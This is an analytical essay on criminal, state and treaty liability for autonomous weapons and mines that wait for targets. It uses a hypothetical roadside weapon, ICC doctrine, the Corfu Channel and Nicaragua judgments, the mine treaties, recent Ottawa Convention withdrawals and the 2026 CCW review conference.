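The four invented cases below differ in what she knows when she activates the weapon. In the last three, the weapon has its usual target profile and strikes nine in ten tanks and one in fifty harvesters.

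| Her foresight | What she knows on the first day | Chance that the weapon hits a harvester within thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Intends such a victim | She has set the weapon for the sound of harvesters, to drive the farmers out | Very high |
| Knows one is nearly certain | The tanks have left for good, and ten harvesters will pass each day | 99.8% |
| Knows of a real risk | A tank will pass every two days on average, and ten harvesters each day | 31% |
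| Could not have known | The farmers have settled abroad, and nothing suggests that their hosts will soon expel them | Close to zero, on her information |

The engineer in the original story falls between the last two cases. She could have asked when the harvest was due, but she may not have thought to ask.

### Whose act the strike is

A criminal court must find that a person acted before it considers anyone's state of mind, and the engineer did nothing on the nineteenth day. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the user still carries out the attack. The relevant war crimes consist of directing, making or launching an attack, and people do this whichever weapon they choose. If the weapon hits civilians by mistake, that affects what a court can conclude about the user's intent, but not whether she carried out an attack.

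Gaeta rejects a rival theory that any physical movement is an act, even that of a remotely operated robot arm. She also mentions a 2019 crash near Los Angeles, in which a Tesla with Autopilot switched on ran a red light and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that waits, because the driver had a duty to keep watch and could have braked, whereas the engineer had no way to intervene.

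Gaeta doubts that programmers can normally commit these crimes, since they usually work in peacetime and have no connection to a particular war. Her colleague Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, thinks they might be able to if they could foresee the crime. This disagreement hardly matters in the valley, where the software did what its programmers intended.

### A victim she intended

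The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, even if nobody dies. A parallel crime in Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted "wilfully" and caused death or serious injury.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default mental element, the state of mind that makes an act criminal. The accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. Greipl (2023) explains in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* that a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

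The engineer who set the weapon to strike harvesters means to hit farmers. Like a terrorist who leaves a bomb in a market, she doesn't know whom she will kill. The crime is defined to protect civilians as a class, so she can commit it without being able to predict which of them the weapon will hit. Greipl discusses a harder example, in which a soldier uses a learning weapon to kill one wounded enemy and it kills another. Many national legal systems have rules for such cases, often called "transferred intent". The engineer's case is easier because she had no particular farmer in mind.

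Low odds would not help her much either. Suppose she expects only one harvester all month and thinks the weapon will probably miss it. Most scholars hold that people can intend a result they think unlikely if they are trying to bring it about. A minority thinks "intent and knowledge" also requires awareness that the result will happen. Even on that reading, the ICC could convict her of attacking civilians, since that crime does not require a result.

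A superior who ordered this would also be liable, and one who did not order it may still be liable through command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one for the engineer. Her state is also responsible, because Article 91 of Protocol I covers all acts by members of its armed forces, including acts that break their orders.

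### A victim she knew was nearly certain

In the second case, the engineer does not want to hurt anyone. Perhaps she knows that the tanks have gone but follows orders to use up her stock of weapons. She can still have intent under Article 30 if she is aware that the weapon will hit a farmer in the ordinary course of events.

The ICC's judges have set a high standard for foresight. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, they required "virtual certainty" in 2009. Greipl cites a later standard from the court, that the accused must find it nearly impossible to foresee that the consequence will not occur. The judges have not expressed either standard as a percentage.

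If ten harvesters and no tanks pass each day, the chance that the weapon strikes a harvester is about 45% within three days, 95% within fifteen and 99.8% within thirty. An engineer who sets the timer to three days takes a serious risk, while one who sets it to thirty probably knows that the weapon will strike a harvester. The timer setting can therefore change her category of fault, even with the same weapon on the same road.

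An attacker can know that civilians will die without directing the attack at them. In Wood's example of the command centre, the attacker knows this, but he has a military target and the harm may be proportionate. The engineer in this case has no military target on the road, so her attack is hard to describe as directed at anything except civilian traffic. The Rome Statute also makes it a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. According to Gaeta, the ICC can prosecute that crime only in wars between states.

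A commander who puts a weapon on each of a hundred roads is nearly certain that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle, though each of his engineers takes only a small risk. An artillery commander in a long war is just as certain that some of his shells will go astray, and that alone doesn't make him guilty of directing attacks at civilians. A court would more likely assess each deployment separately and treat the expected harm as a matter of proportionality and precautions.

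Gaeta suggests that someone may have intent if she uses a weapon that has already struck unintended targets. This seems right if she knows the weapon often does this. If it had struck a wrong target once in a thousand uses, she would know of the risk, but another wrong strike would not be nearly certain.

Sometimes only headquarters knows that the tanks have left. If an officer there sends out an engineer who still believes her scouts, she lacks the mental element, but the officer may have it. The Rome Statute covers committing a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent.

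### A risk she took

Most of the legal dispute concerns the third case, in which the engineer knows there is about a one-in-three chance of hitting a harvester. Recklessness roughly means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Civil-law countries have a similar category, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees that harm is possible and accepts it.

In 2007, the ICC's pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, held that Article 30 covers people who accept a risk in this way. The judges in *Bemba* disagreed two years later, and the court has followed them since. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the resulting standard as narrow and increasingly unsuited to complex autonomous operations.

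The word "wilfully" in Protocol I is wider. In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC interprets it as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the Protocol's crime to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal held that he must have made the attacks intentionally, but that it was enough if he should have known the victims were civilians. Gaeta treats this as a recklessness standard and notes that a Bosnian court later took the same approach.

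Whether the engineer is convicted could therefore depend on which court tries her. The ICC would probably acquit her of attacking civilians, because she neither wanted to hit a farmer nor thought it nearly certain that she would. A national court applying the Protocol's standard might convict her if the risk was unjustified. She could not defend herself in either court by saying that she did not know which farmer would come down the road, because she knew that farmers would use it.

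Taking a 31% risk isn't automatically reckless, because the law of war permits some civilian harm in attacks on military targets. A court would have to consider how important the tanks were and whether she could have used a shorter timer. Courts would often be judging close military decisions after somebody had died, which is one reason to hesitate before making recklessness a war crime.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that the crime of attacking civilians should include risk-taking. But she concludes that even this would not cover most cases where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what its user notices and believes. Coco describes two such effects. Operators with automation bias trust a machine despite contrary information, and complacent operators stop paying attention. An operator who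 trusts a screen labelled "tank" may never consider that the vehicle might be civilian. The engineer has no screen, but she may overlook the harvest in much the same way, and if she does, she has not consciously accepted the risk.

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, is less worried about such gaps. Soldiers already escape liability when they genuinely mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank, or when a reliable missile malfunctions. He thinks a gap with autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than this existing one. Bo replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that people should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, since officials often use the word "mistake" for failures throughout a targeting process. Bo adds that nobody can compare human and machine error rates without proper statistics on human errors.

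Heller's comparison fits the roadside weapon less well than it fits a drone strike. The soldier who mistakes a truck for a tank has looked at the truck and formed a belief about it. The engineer never had a belief about the harvester, so a court could assess only her beliefs about the road. That may not help her, because the court would then examine how carefully she studied the road.

Bo had found no prosecutions over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting by 2025, so all of this is prediction. She expects courts to move towards asking which risks people could foresee and understand, but warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In aviation, investigators kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The equivalent in the valley would be prosecuting the engineer for a thirty-day setting that headquarters had chosen.

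Command responsibility does not reliably solve this problem. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and the website Rethinking SLIC points out that a machine without a guilty mind may be unable to commit one. The engineer could be the subordinate, but if the ICC finds that she lacked intent, she has committed no crime either. The lower "should have known" standard then does not apply to her superior. Prosecutors would have to charge him with the attack itself and prove that he intended it.

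### A strike she could not have known about

The engineer in the fourth case has a strong defence in any criminal court. Her superiors do too, unless they knew more than she did or heard about the expulsion during the wait.

The original engineer may have been negligent, since she could have asked about the harvest. A national military code might punish her for neglecting her duties, but ordinary negligence does not satisfy Article 30 or the "wilfully" requirement. A war crime charge would probably fail unless prosecutors could show that she had thought about the farmers' return.

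Her state's liability is less clear. The law of state responsibility does not generally require fault. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that this includes acts involving artificial intelligence. Lawyers disagree about whether hitting a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta says it does, but other scholars think the targeting rules implicitly allow such mistakes. The state would owe reparation for the farmer's death in all four cases on Gaeta's view, but might owe nothing in the fourth if the other scholars are right.

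Bérénice Boutin instead raises a problem with attribution. As Gaeta describes her argument, the link between the human decision and the breach is too weak for ordinary attribution when nobody can intervene after launch. Boutin would treat such a weapon as something that operates under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that attribution does not depend on physical causation. The engineer belongs to the armed forces and was performing a state function when she deployed the weapon, which is enough for attribution. Gaeta adds that the opposite view would let states blame software that nobody can explain. Her reply is convincing, and it applies even more clearly to a simple acoustic weapon that behaved as its makers intended.

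### When the fault occurs

Under the projectile model, the engineer can be at fault only for deciding to activate the weapon, since everything afterwards carries out that decision. A court should therefore look at what she knew on the first day. Under the mine model, she created a lasting hazard, so she and her superiors could be at fault for where they left it and for failing to warn people about it or disarm it later.

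The two models give different results if somebody learns of the danger during the wait. Suppose the weapon has a recall link, and on the twelfth day her commander reads a report that the farmers are back but leaves the weapon on. Criminal law generally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to coincide. On the projectile model, he acted before he knew of the danger, so the two did not coincide. On the mine model, he had a duty to remove the hazard and knowingly failed to do so.

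English law dealt with a similar problem in *R v Miller* (1983). A squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, become aware of it and done nothing.

The same reasoning may be harder to use at the ICC. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), committing a crime by omission seems possible only for crimes that require a result. The Protocol's version of the crime requires death or serious injury, so a commander could commit it by letting the weapon fire. The Rome Statute's version concerns the conduct of directing an attack, and a commander who merely leaves a weapon on may not have directed one. A prosecutor could answer that if an attack lasts until the weapon strikes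 or expires, the commander is still directing it until then.

Bo has also studied who is liable for this kind of failure. The Asser Institute, the research centre where she works, gives the example of a weapon that its users have set to attack military targets such as tanks, but that attacks a bus full of civilians. Bo expects omissions to become the main form of wrongdoing as people move from choosing targets to supervising machines. There are fewer possible omissions with a weapon that has no communications link, but someone could still fail to send a patrol or warn the farmers.

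### Two judgments about mines

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the court did not establish who had laid the mines. It also refused to presume that Albania knew about them merely because they were in its waters.

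But Albania alone controlled the coast, so the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching destroyers. Albania did neither, although a lookout post had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion.

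The second case arose in early 1984, when people acting for the United States laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The American government issued no public warning, and the mines damaged ships and injured people. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the court held that laying the mines was unlawful and, by fourteen votes to one, that failing to make their existence and location known was a separate breach. Knowledge was easier to establish than in *Corfu Channel* because the president had authorised the operation.

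In both cases, the court treated silence about a known hazard as a wrong in its own right, which fits the mine model. Neither state needed to know, when the mines were laid, which ship would hit one. *Corfu Channel* also shows that a state can be liable for a weapon it may not have laid. If the engineer's army left the valley after a truce, and an allied army took over, found her map and told nobody, the ally could be liable for what happened next.

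The cases do not apply directly to a hidden weapon on a battlefield. Albania and Britain were at peace, and the court said the demands of humanity are even more exacting in peace than in war. The Nicaraguan mines endangered ships from countries outside the conflict. An army at war can also object that a warning would reveal its weapon, but that objection no longer holds once the tanks have left.

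Neither Britain nor Nicaragua received prompt payment after winning its case. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Britain and Albania did not settle the matter until 1992. The United States withdrew from the *Nicaragua* proceedings before the final judgment and paid nothing, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

### Payment without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2022), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the law of war has a "built-in accountability gap", since nobody owes a civilian anything for harm that was unintended and lawful. She proposes an international system in which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not the harm was lawful. Prosecutors could still charge individuals with war crimes. She had earlier made a narrower proposal about autonomous weapons.

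Liability without fault is common for dangerous activities. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for the damage they cause even if it was careful, and under a 1972 treaty, states are absolutely liable for damage that their space objects cause on the ground. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, the farmer's family would need to prove only that the weapon killed him in all four versions of the valley.

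The proposal would also change armies' incentives. In the earlier case of a weapon with sixteen days left to run after the tanks had gone, a recall link and daily checks cut the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from about 47% to at most about 4%. If the state had to pay $1 million for each strike on a civilian vehicle, these measures would save it at least $430,000 per weapon on average. Liability based on fault can instead give the army a reason not to check.

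In an article by the Future of Life Institute, Asaro observes that some carmakers plan to accept strict liability for self-driving cars, but that weapons carry a special moral burden because their users intend harm. Another objection is that a fixed payment could make civilian deaths look like an operating cost, and rich states could afford more of them. Keeping criminal law in force reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because criminal law rarely applies to unintended harm.

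A second objection is that if states had to pay only for harm from autonomous weapons, a commander might shell the road instead, even if shelling would kill more people. Crootof's broader proposal avoids this by covering other weapons too. But a state would then also have to pay when its army had taken every precaution while fighting an enemy who hid among civilians, and that enemy might gain from putting civilians in danger. The system would need some way to divide the costs between the two sides.

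Proof would remain difficult. The family would have to show that the engineer's weapon, and not an enemy mine, destroyed the harvester, though it would not have to show what she knew. Crootof writes that equipment, user, data and communication errors compound one another. Liability without fault removes the need to separate these errors within one army, but it does not settle which army is responsible when two blame each other.

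The most serious obstacle is probably political, because states would have to agree to the system and those that fight most often would pay most. *Corfu Channel* and *Nicaragua* suggest that even a state that loses in court may not pay. An army could introduce a version of the proposal on its own by paying for civilian harm without admitting fault.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Compensation does not settle whether anyone is to blame. Philosophers call the suspected absence of a responsible person a "responsibility gap". According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. In Sparrow's version, it is unfair to blame the designers or the commander for what an unpredictable machine does, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.

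Taddeo and Blanchard propose to close the gap with what they call a "moral gambit". They hold that blame is normally justified only if a person intended an outcome, caused it, understood what she was doing and had a choice. A weapon's user may not meet all of these conditions, so simply assigning her the blame would be unfair. But she can accept responsibility beforehand for everything the weapon may do, foreseen or not, while hoping that nothing goes wrong. She must do so voluntarily, with full information about the risks, and as an individual rather than by virtue of her rank.

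They allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because the user of a lethal one would be gambling with other people's lives. Killing a soldier by an unintended act would also break the terms on which, in their view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked. They classify weapons by purpose, so one meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal. The roadside weapon is hard to classify because its users want to destroy a tank but know a crew is inside. Their definition of autonomous weapons probably excludes it anyway, although they attribute unpredictability partly to the surroundings, and the engineer faces that problem too.

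People can accept some kinds of responsibility in advance. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan takes on a duty to pay if the friend defaults. Similarly, the engineer could promise to answer the investigators' questions, face the farmer's family and resign if the weapon hits a civilian. But the guarantor does not become a defaulter when the friend stops paying, and it isn't clear that the engineer can become blameworthy by agreeing to be.

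Suppose a hundred engineers accept the gambit on a hundred similar roads, and about four of their weapons hit civilian vehicles. Taddeo and Blanchard want those four engineers to accept blame as an assessment of their moral character. Yet they made the same decision as the other ninety-six, on the same information. If the decision was reasonable, it is hard to see what it reveals as wrong with their characters. If it was reckless, all hundred deserve blame, whether or not they accept it. Some philosophers think outcomes can make a person more blameworthy, but they don't make this depend on whether she agreed beforehand to accept blame.

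Himmelreich gives a simpler account, in which a commander is responsible because she controlled whether to deploy the weapon, provided she had a real alternative that did not carry the same risk. She does not need to have specially accepted responsibility. The account also draws attention to the officer who could have refused or shortened the mission, who may not be the one who activated the weapon.

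The gambit could have the opposite effect in an army. An engineer ordered to place the weapon cannot easily refuse, and if she does, her commander can look for someone who will agree. He may then cite that person's consent if something goes wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard would not count consent under pressure as valid, but an army might find it convenient to do so.

Accepting the gambit cannot give the engineer a criminal intent she lacked. It could still hurt her in court, because a signed statement that she understood the danger to farmers would be good evidence of recklessness under Protocol I. An officer who never discussed the danger would leave less evidence.

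The engineer's consent may make it fairer to blame her, but the farmer never agreed to the risk. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves rule out the gambit with lethal weapons for this reason, and it applies to the farmer even if the weapon was meant only to destroy a vehicle.

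## Rules on how long and where a weapon may wait

A rule that kept the weapon off the farmer's road at harvest time would have helped him more than compensation can help his family. States have written roughly similar rules for mines since 1907. These rules limit how long a mine may stay dangerous, where armed forces may put it and what may set it off. They do not require anyone to predict which ship, vehicle or person will encounter it.

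### One hour adrift

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) deals with sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. Its drafters conceded in the preamble that they could not forbid such mines, and set out to make peaceful shipping as safe as the war allowed. Article 1 contains three rules:

- Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the crew that laid them.
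- Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.
- Torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed.

The first rule limits dwell time, counted from when the crew loses control of the mine rather than when they lay it. The one-hour limit keeps the dangerous area small. After an hour, a mine drifting at two knots in an unknown direction could be anywhere inside a circle of about 13 square nautical miles. After a day, the circle covers about 7,200. An anchored mine may wait longer because it stays where the crew put it, but only until its chain breaks.

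The torpedo rule covers torpedoes that have missed their target. The projectile model describes a torpedo well while it is running towards the ship chosen by the crew that fired it. After a miss, the torpedo is in effect a mine, a loose explosive charge that any ship may run into.

The rest of the Convention is weaker. Governments promise to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within "a limited time", but Article 3 sets no deadline. If they stop watching the mines, they must tell shipowners where the danger is as soon as military needs permit. Article 2 forbids a navy to mine the enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a navy can escape the rule by claiming a second purpose. Under Article 7, the Convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it.

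*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since, but that it helped shape customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. The treaty also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's noise, magnetism or pressure without contact. CAPTOR was an influence mine, so the rules on contact mines did not cover the months it spent moored, though the torpedo rule arguably covered the few minutes after it fired.

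### Timers, fences and guards

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), or Amended Protocol II, is part of the CCW, the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. It took effect in December 1998 and had 106 parties in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. It governs mines, booby-traps and some similar devices on land, but not anti-ship mines, and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

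The Protocol defines a mine as a munition "placed under, on or near the ground or other surface area" that explodes because a person or vehicle is present, close by or touching it. The roadside weapon probably meets this definition, even though it shoots at a vehicle from a distance.

If it does, the engineer's army has several duties that the general law of war states less clearly. Article 3 classes as indiscriminate "any placement" of a mine that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. An army can therefore break the rule on the day it lays the mine, before anyone comes near it. The Protocol judges the placement itself, so the rule applies even though placement was the least plausible answer to the question of when an attack happens. Planners must also consider the effect on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield", which would include a harvest three weeks away.

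The army must also record where each minefield is, what kind of mines it contains, when soldiers laid them and how long they will work. Once active hostilities end, whoever controls the area must clear the mines or keep civilians away from them. So if a lasting truce began on the tenth day, that duty would fall to the army that held the valley. The engineer's army would generally have to hand over her records.

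Fixed time limits apply only to anti-personnel mines, and they depend on how the army protects civilians:

| Protection | How long the mines may wait |
|---|---|
| Soldiers monitor a marked area with a fence or similar barrier | No fixed limit, but the army must clear the mines before it abandons the area |
| The unit that laid the mines stays close by and keeps civilians out, without a fence | 72 hours, and only for mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees |
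| None of these | The mines must destroy or disable themselves on a schedule |

The Protocol's Technical Annex sets the schedule. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when a component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, though some of those might already be disabled, and up to ten could still explode after 120 days.

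Unguarded mines can wait a month but guarded ones only three days, probably because unguarded mines have a mechanism that ends the danger, while guarded ones depend on people to end it. People may not be able to do so. If the enemy drives an army out of a fenced area, the Protocol excuses the army from guarding and clearing the mines there for as long as it cannot return.

The rules for anti-vehicle mines are much looser. When an army scatters them by artillery or from aircraft, they must, "to the extent feasible", have a timer and a backup so that a mine stops working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army laid it. Of all the rules in the three mine treaties, this comes closest to covering cases where the reason for using a weapon lapses while it waits. But a timer can't detect that the tanks have left, so someone has to guess the right period beforehand.

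The Protocol sets no time limit for anti-vehicle mines that soldiers place by hand, so it did not require the engineer's thirty-day timer. Even the stricter time limits for anti-personnel mines would have allowed her weapon to be active on the nineteenth day, when it hit the harvester.

### A ban that depends on the trigger

The *Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (1997), known as the Ottawa Convention, forbids its parties ever to use a mine whose designers meant it to explode when a person is present, close by or touching it, if the explosion can injure or kill. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined areas within ten, though the other parties can extend the clearance deadline.

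The ban on anti-personnel mines applies regardless of how long a mine stays active or how well it identifies targets. A mine that recognised rifles and switched itself off after ten minutes would be as illegal as a tripwire mine that lasts for decades. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also means that an army gains no legal benefit from building a safer anti-personnel mine.

Mines that respond to vehicles remain legal. Sauer writes that the exemption covers them only if they have no anti-handling device, which sets off a mine when somebody tampers with it. But under Article 2 of the treaty, vehicle mines with such devices "are not considered anti-personnel mines as a result of being so equipped". Austria declared the same understanding of Amended Protocol II in 1998, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Like a banned mine, a vehicle mine with an anti-handling device may kill a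 child who tries to move it.

The PARM mine falls outside the Ottawa Convention's ban because it is designed for a tank to set off. Sauer also suggests that the mine is compatible with the Convention because it switches itself off after a time, but the Convention has no rule about timers for vehicle mines.

### Weapons that wait in the air

The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II do not apply to a drone that circles above a village for six hours and dives at the first person its sensor detects, because the drone is not placed on or near the ground. The Ottawa Convention would ban the same sensor and explosive if they were fixed to a stake in the ground. The drone's users must still follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but no fixed limits apply to how long or where it may wait.

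The drafters of the 1990s probably saw no gap, because the weapons that then lay in wait for people were on the ground. For states that have joined all three treaties, the coverage is now roughly this:

| Weapon | Hague Convention VIII | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | One-hour limit | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| CAPTOR | Arguably its torpedo | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
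| Tripwire mine | Outside its scope | Fence and guards, or self-destruction | Total ban |
| Roadside weapon, placed by hand | Outside its scope | General duties, no fixed time limit | Outside its scope |
| Harpy | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Drone that circles and attacks people | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Drone that lands, waits and attacks people by itself | Outside its scope | Arguable | Arguable |

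The last row could matter in Ukraine if software replaces the drone pilots who now keep watch through a cable. An autonomous drone on the ground would wait for a person's presence, much like a mine. Amended Protocol II covers mines dropped by aircraft as well as those laid by hand, so it could apply to a drone that flew into place. But a lawyer could argue that the drone is not a mine, because it is designed to fly and explodes only after taking off again. If it waited for lorries instead of soldiers, the Ottawa Convention would not apply in any case.

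Drones that only carry mines don't raise this difficulty, because once the mines are on the ground, they are like any others. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* ("Threats to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines"), an AFP report from November 2026, describes 3D-printed mines that Ukrainian forces drop from drones.

### Five states leave the Ottawa Convention

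Five European states withdrew from the Ottawa Convention in 2025 and 2026, the first ever to do so:

| State | Gave notice | Left | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war against Ukraine; the widest possible choice of defences |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Greater threat to states that border Russia and Belarus |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion and help to deter one |
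| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Defence needs as its security has deteriorated |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Russia's military build-up and its use of mines |

In March 2025, the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland announced that they would recommend leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs states in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) that leaving will let Finland reintroduce these mines. Before Poland left, it told the other parties that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". On the day its withdrawal took effect, its deputy defence minister told the Associated Press (2026) that Poland would use anti-personnel and anti-tank mines on its eastern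 border.

Lithuania gave the most detailed military reasons, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It said anti-personnel mines would strengthen its barriers against an advancing army and put psychological pressure on enemy soldiers, leading to fatigue and poor discipline. The pressure comes from not knowing where the next mine is. Lithuania also observed that treaty membership had not protected Ukraine, because Russia, which never joined, used anti-personnel mines there.

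Estonia made a similar case. In the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), its foreign ministry calls withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response" and expects anti-personnel mines to be useful alongside other weapons. Both governments argued that they needed the mines, not that the mines had become better at sparing civilians.

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. According to the AFP report, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, and 84% of the victims whose status was known were civilians. These figures support the concern about civilians, but they are not specific to the five countries. They also can't show whether Lithuania would be safer without the mines, since an invasion would kill civilians too.

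The treaty's exit clause may have encouraged states to leave early. Under Article 20, a state's withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while that state is in an armed conflict. This holds states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while still at peace. Ukraine did not leave and remains a party. It says it has suspended the treaty during the invasion, although parties undertake never to use the mines "under any circumstances".

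These states still face some limits after leaving the ban. Lithuania pledged to follow Amended Protocol II by fencing and marking mined areas, having soldiers monitor them, keeping records and clearing the mines promptly after the fighting. Rules on time and place therefore replace the total ban on its anti-personnel mines. About 162 countries remain in the Ottawa Convention, and Lebanon joined in 2026, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the number of exits as the largest from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

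### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It repeated this call in November 2026, Anews reported. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 would limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long it may operate and over how large an area.

Much of this extends mine law to other weapons. The ban on targeting people resembles the Ottawa rule but is not limited to weapons placed on or near the ground, so it would also cover a drone circling above a village. The limits on time and area resemble those in the Hague Convention and Amended Protocol II, but the ICRC has not proposed a number of hours or square kilometres. The limit on target types would favour objects that are military by nature, so an army could set a weapon to attack tanks but not vans, even in a war where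 vans carry ammunition.

In Wood's example of the command centre, the drone would kill fewer civilians than the bomb, but the ICRC's ban on weapons that select people as targets would prohibit the drone. The attacker would be left with the bomb, if the law still allowed him to attack at all. Defenders of the ban could answer that armies would not limit such drones to single buildings for long, and that software which mistakes a mop for a rifle would kill far more people in a town. That answer is reasonable for weapons that roam or wait, but less convincing for a drone that a crew sends into a building they have chosen and watched.

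The three mine treaties set no precedent for banning unpredictable weapons, because none of them makes a mine's legality depend on how well its user can predict what it will do.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, members gave the group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. The experts are to make a recommendation on that too, and may propose a new protocol.

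The outcome fell short of the binding treaty the UN had hoped for. Its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before.

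Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Campaigners also say these weapons will be harder to regulate once they are common.

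The proposal failed partly because the CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. CNA attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, which it says want more freedom to develop these weapons. Advocacy groups mainly blame Russia. These are outsiders' accounts of the two governments' motives. The United States' preferred wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is consistent with CNA's account because it lets each army decide what is appropriate. But a government could also prefer it because a naval gun and a loitering munition need different levels of human judgment.

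States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW instead of waiting for consensus there. Supporters of a total ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, a year after the CCW's members had agreed only on the limits in Amended Protocol II. The ban is much stronger than those limits, but 35 states remain outside it, including China, India, Russia and the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to attract these states, and the recent withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that members who feel threatened may leave if their enemies have not joined.

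### Predictability as a legal test

A ban on unpredictable weapons has to specify what the user must be able to predict. If the user must know which object or person the weapon will hit, the ban covers nearly every weapon that waits, including CAPTOR, which posed very little danger to civilians. If the user only has to know what kind of thing it will hit, the ban allows the tripwire mine, because the user knows that the mine will kill whoever walks into it. Most of the world has banned that mine, and the need to cover such weapons may be why the ICRC needs its separate ban on targeting people.

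States could also sign the rule and still disagree about what the word means. Blanchard and Taddeo consider autonomous weapons unpredictable by nature, so they could read the rule as banning all of them. Wood thinks a weapon need only be predictable enough for its mission, and could read the rule as banning hardly any.

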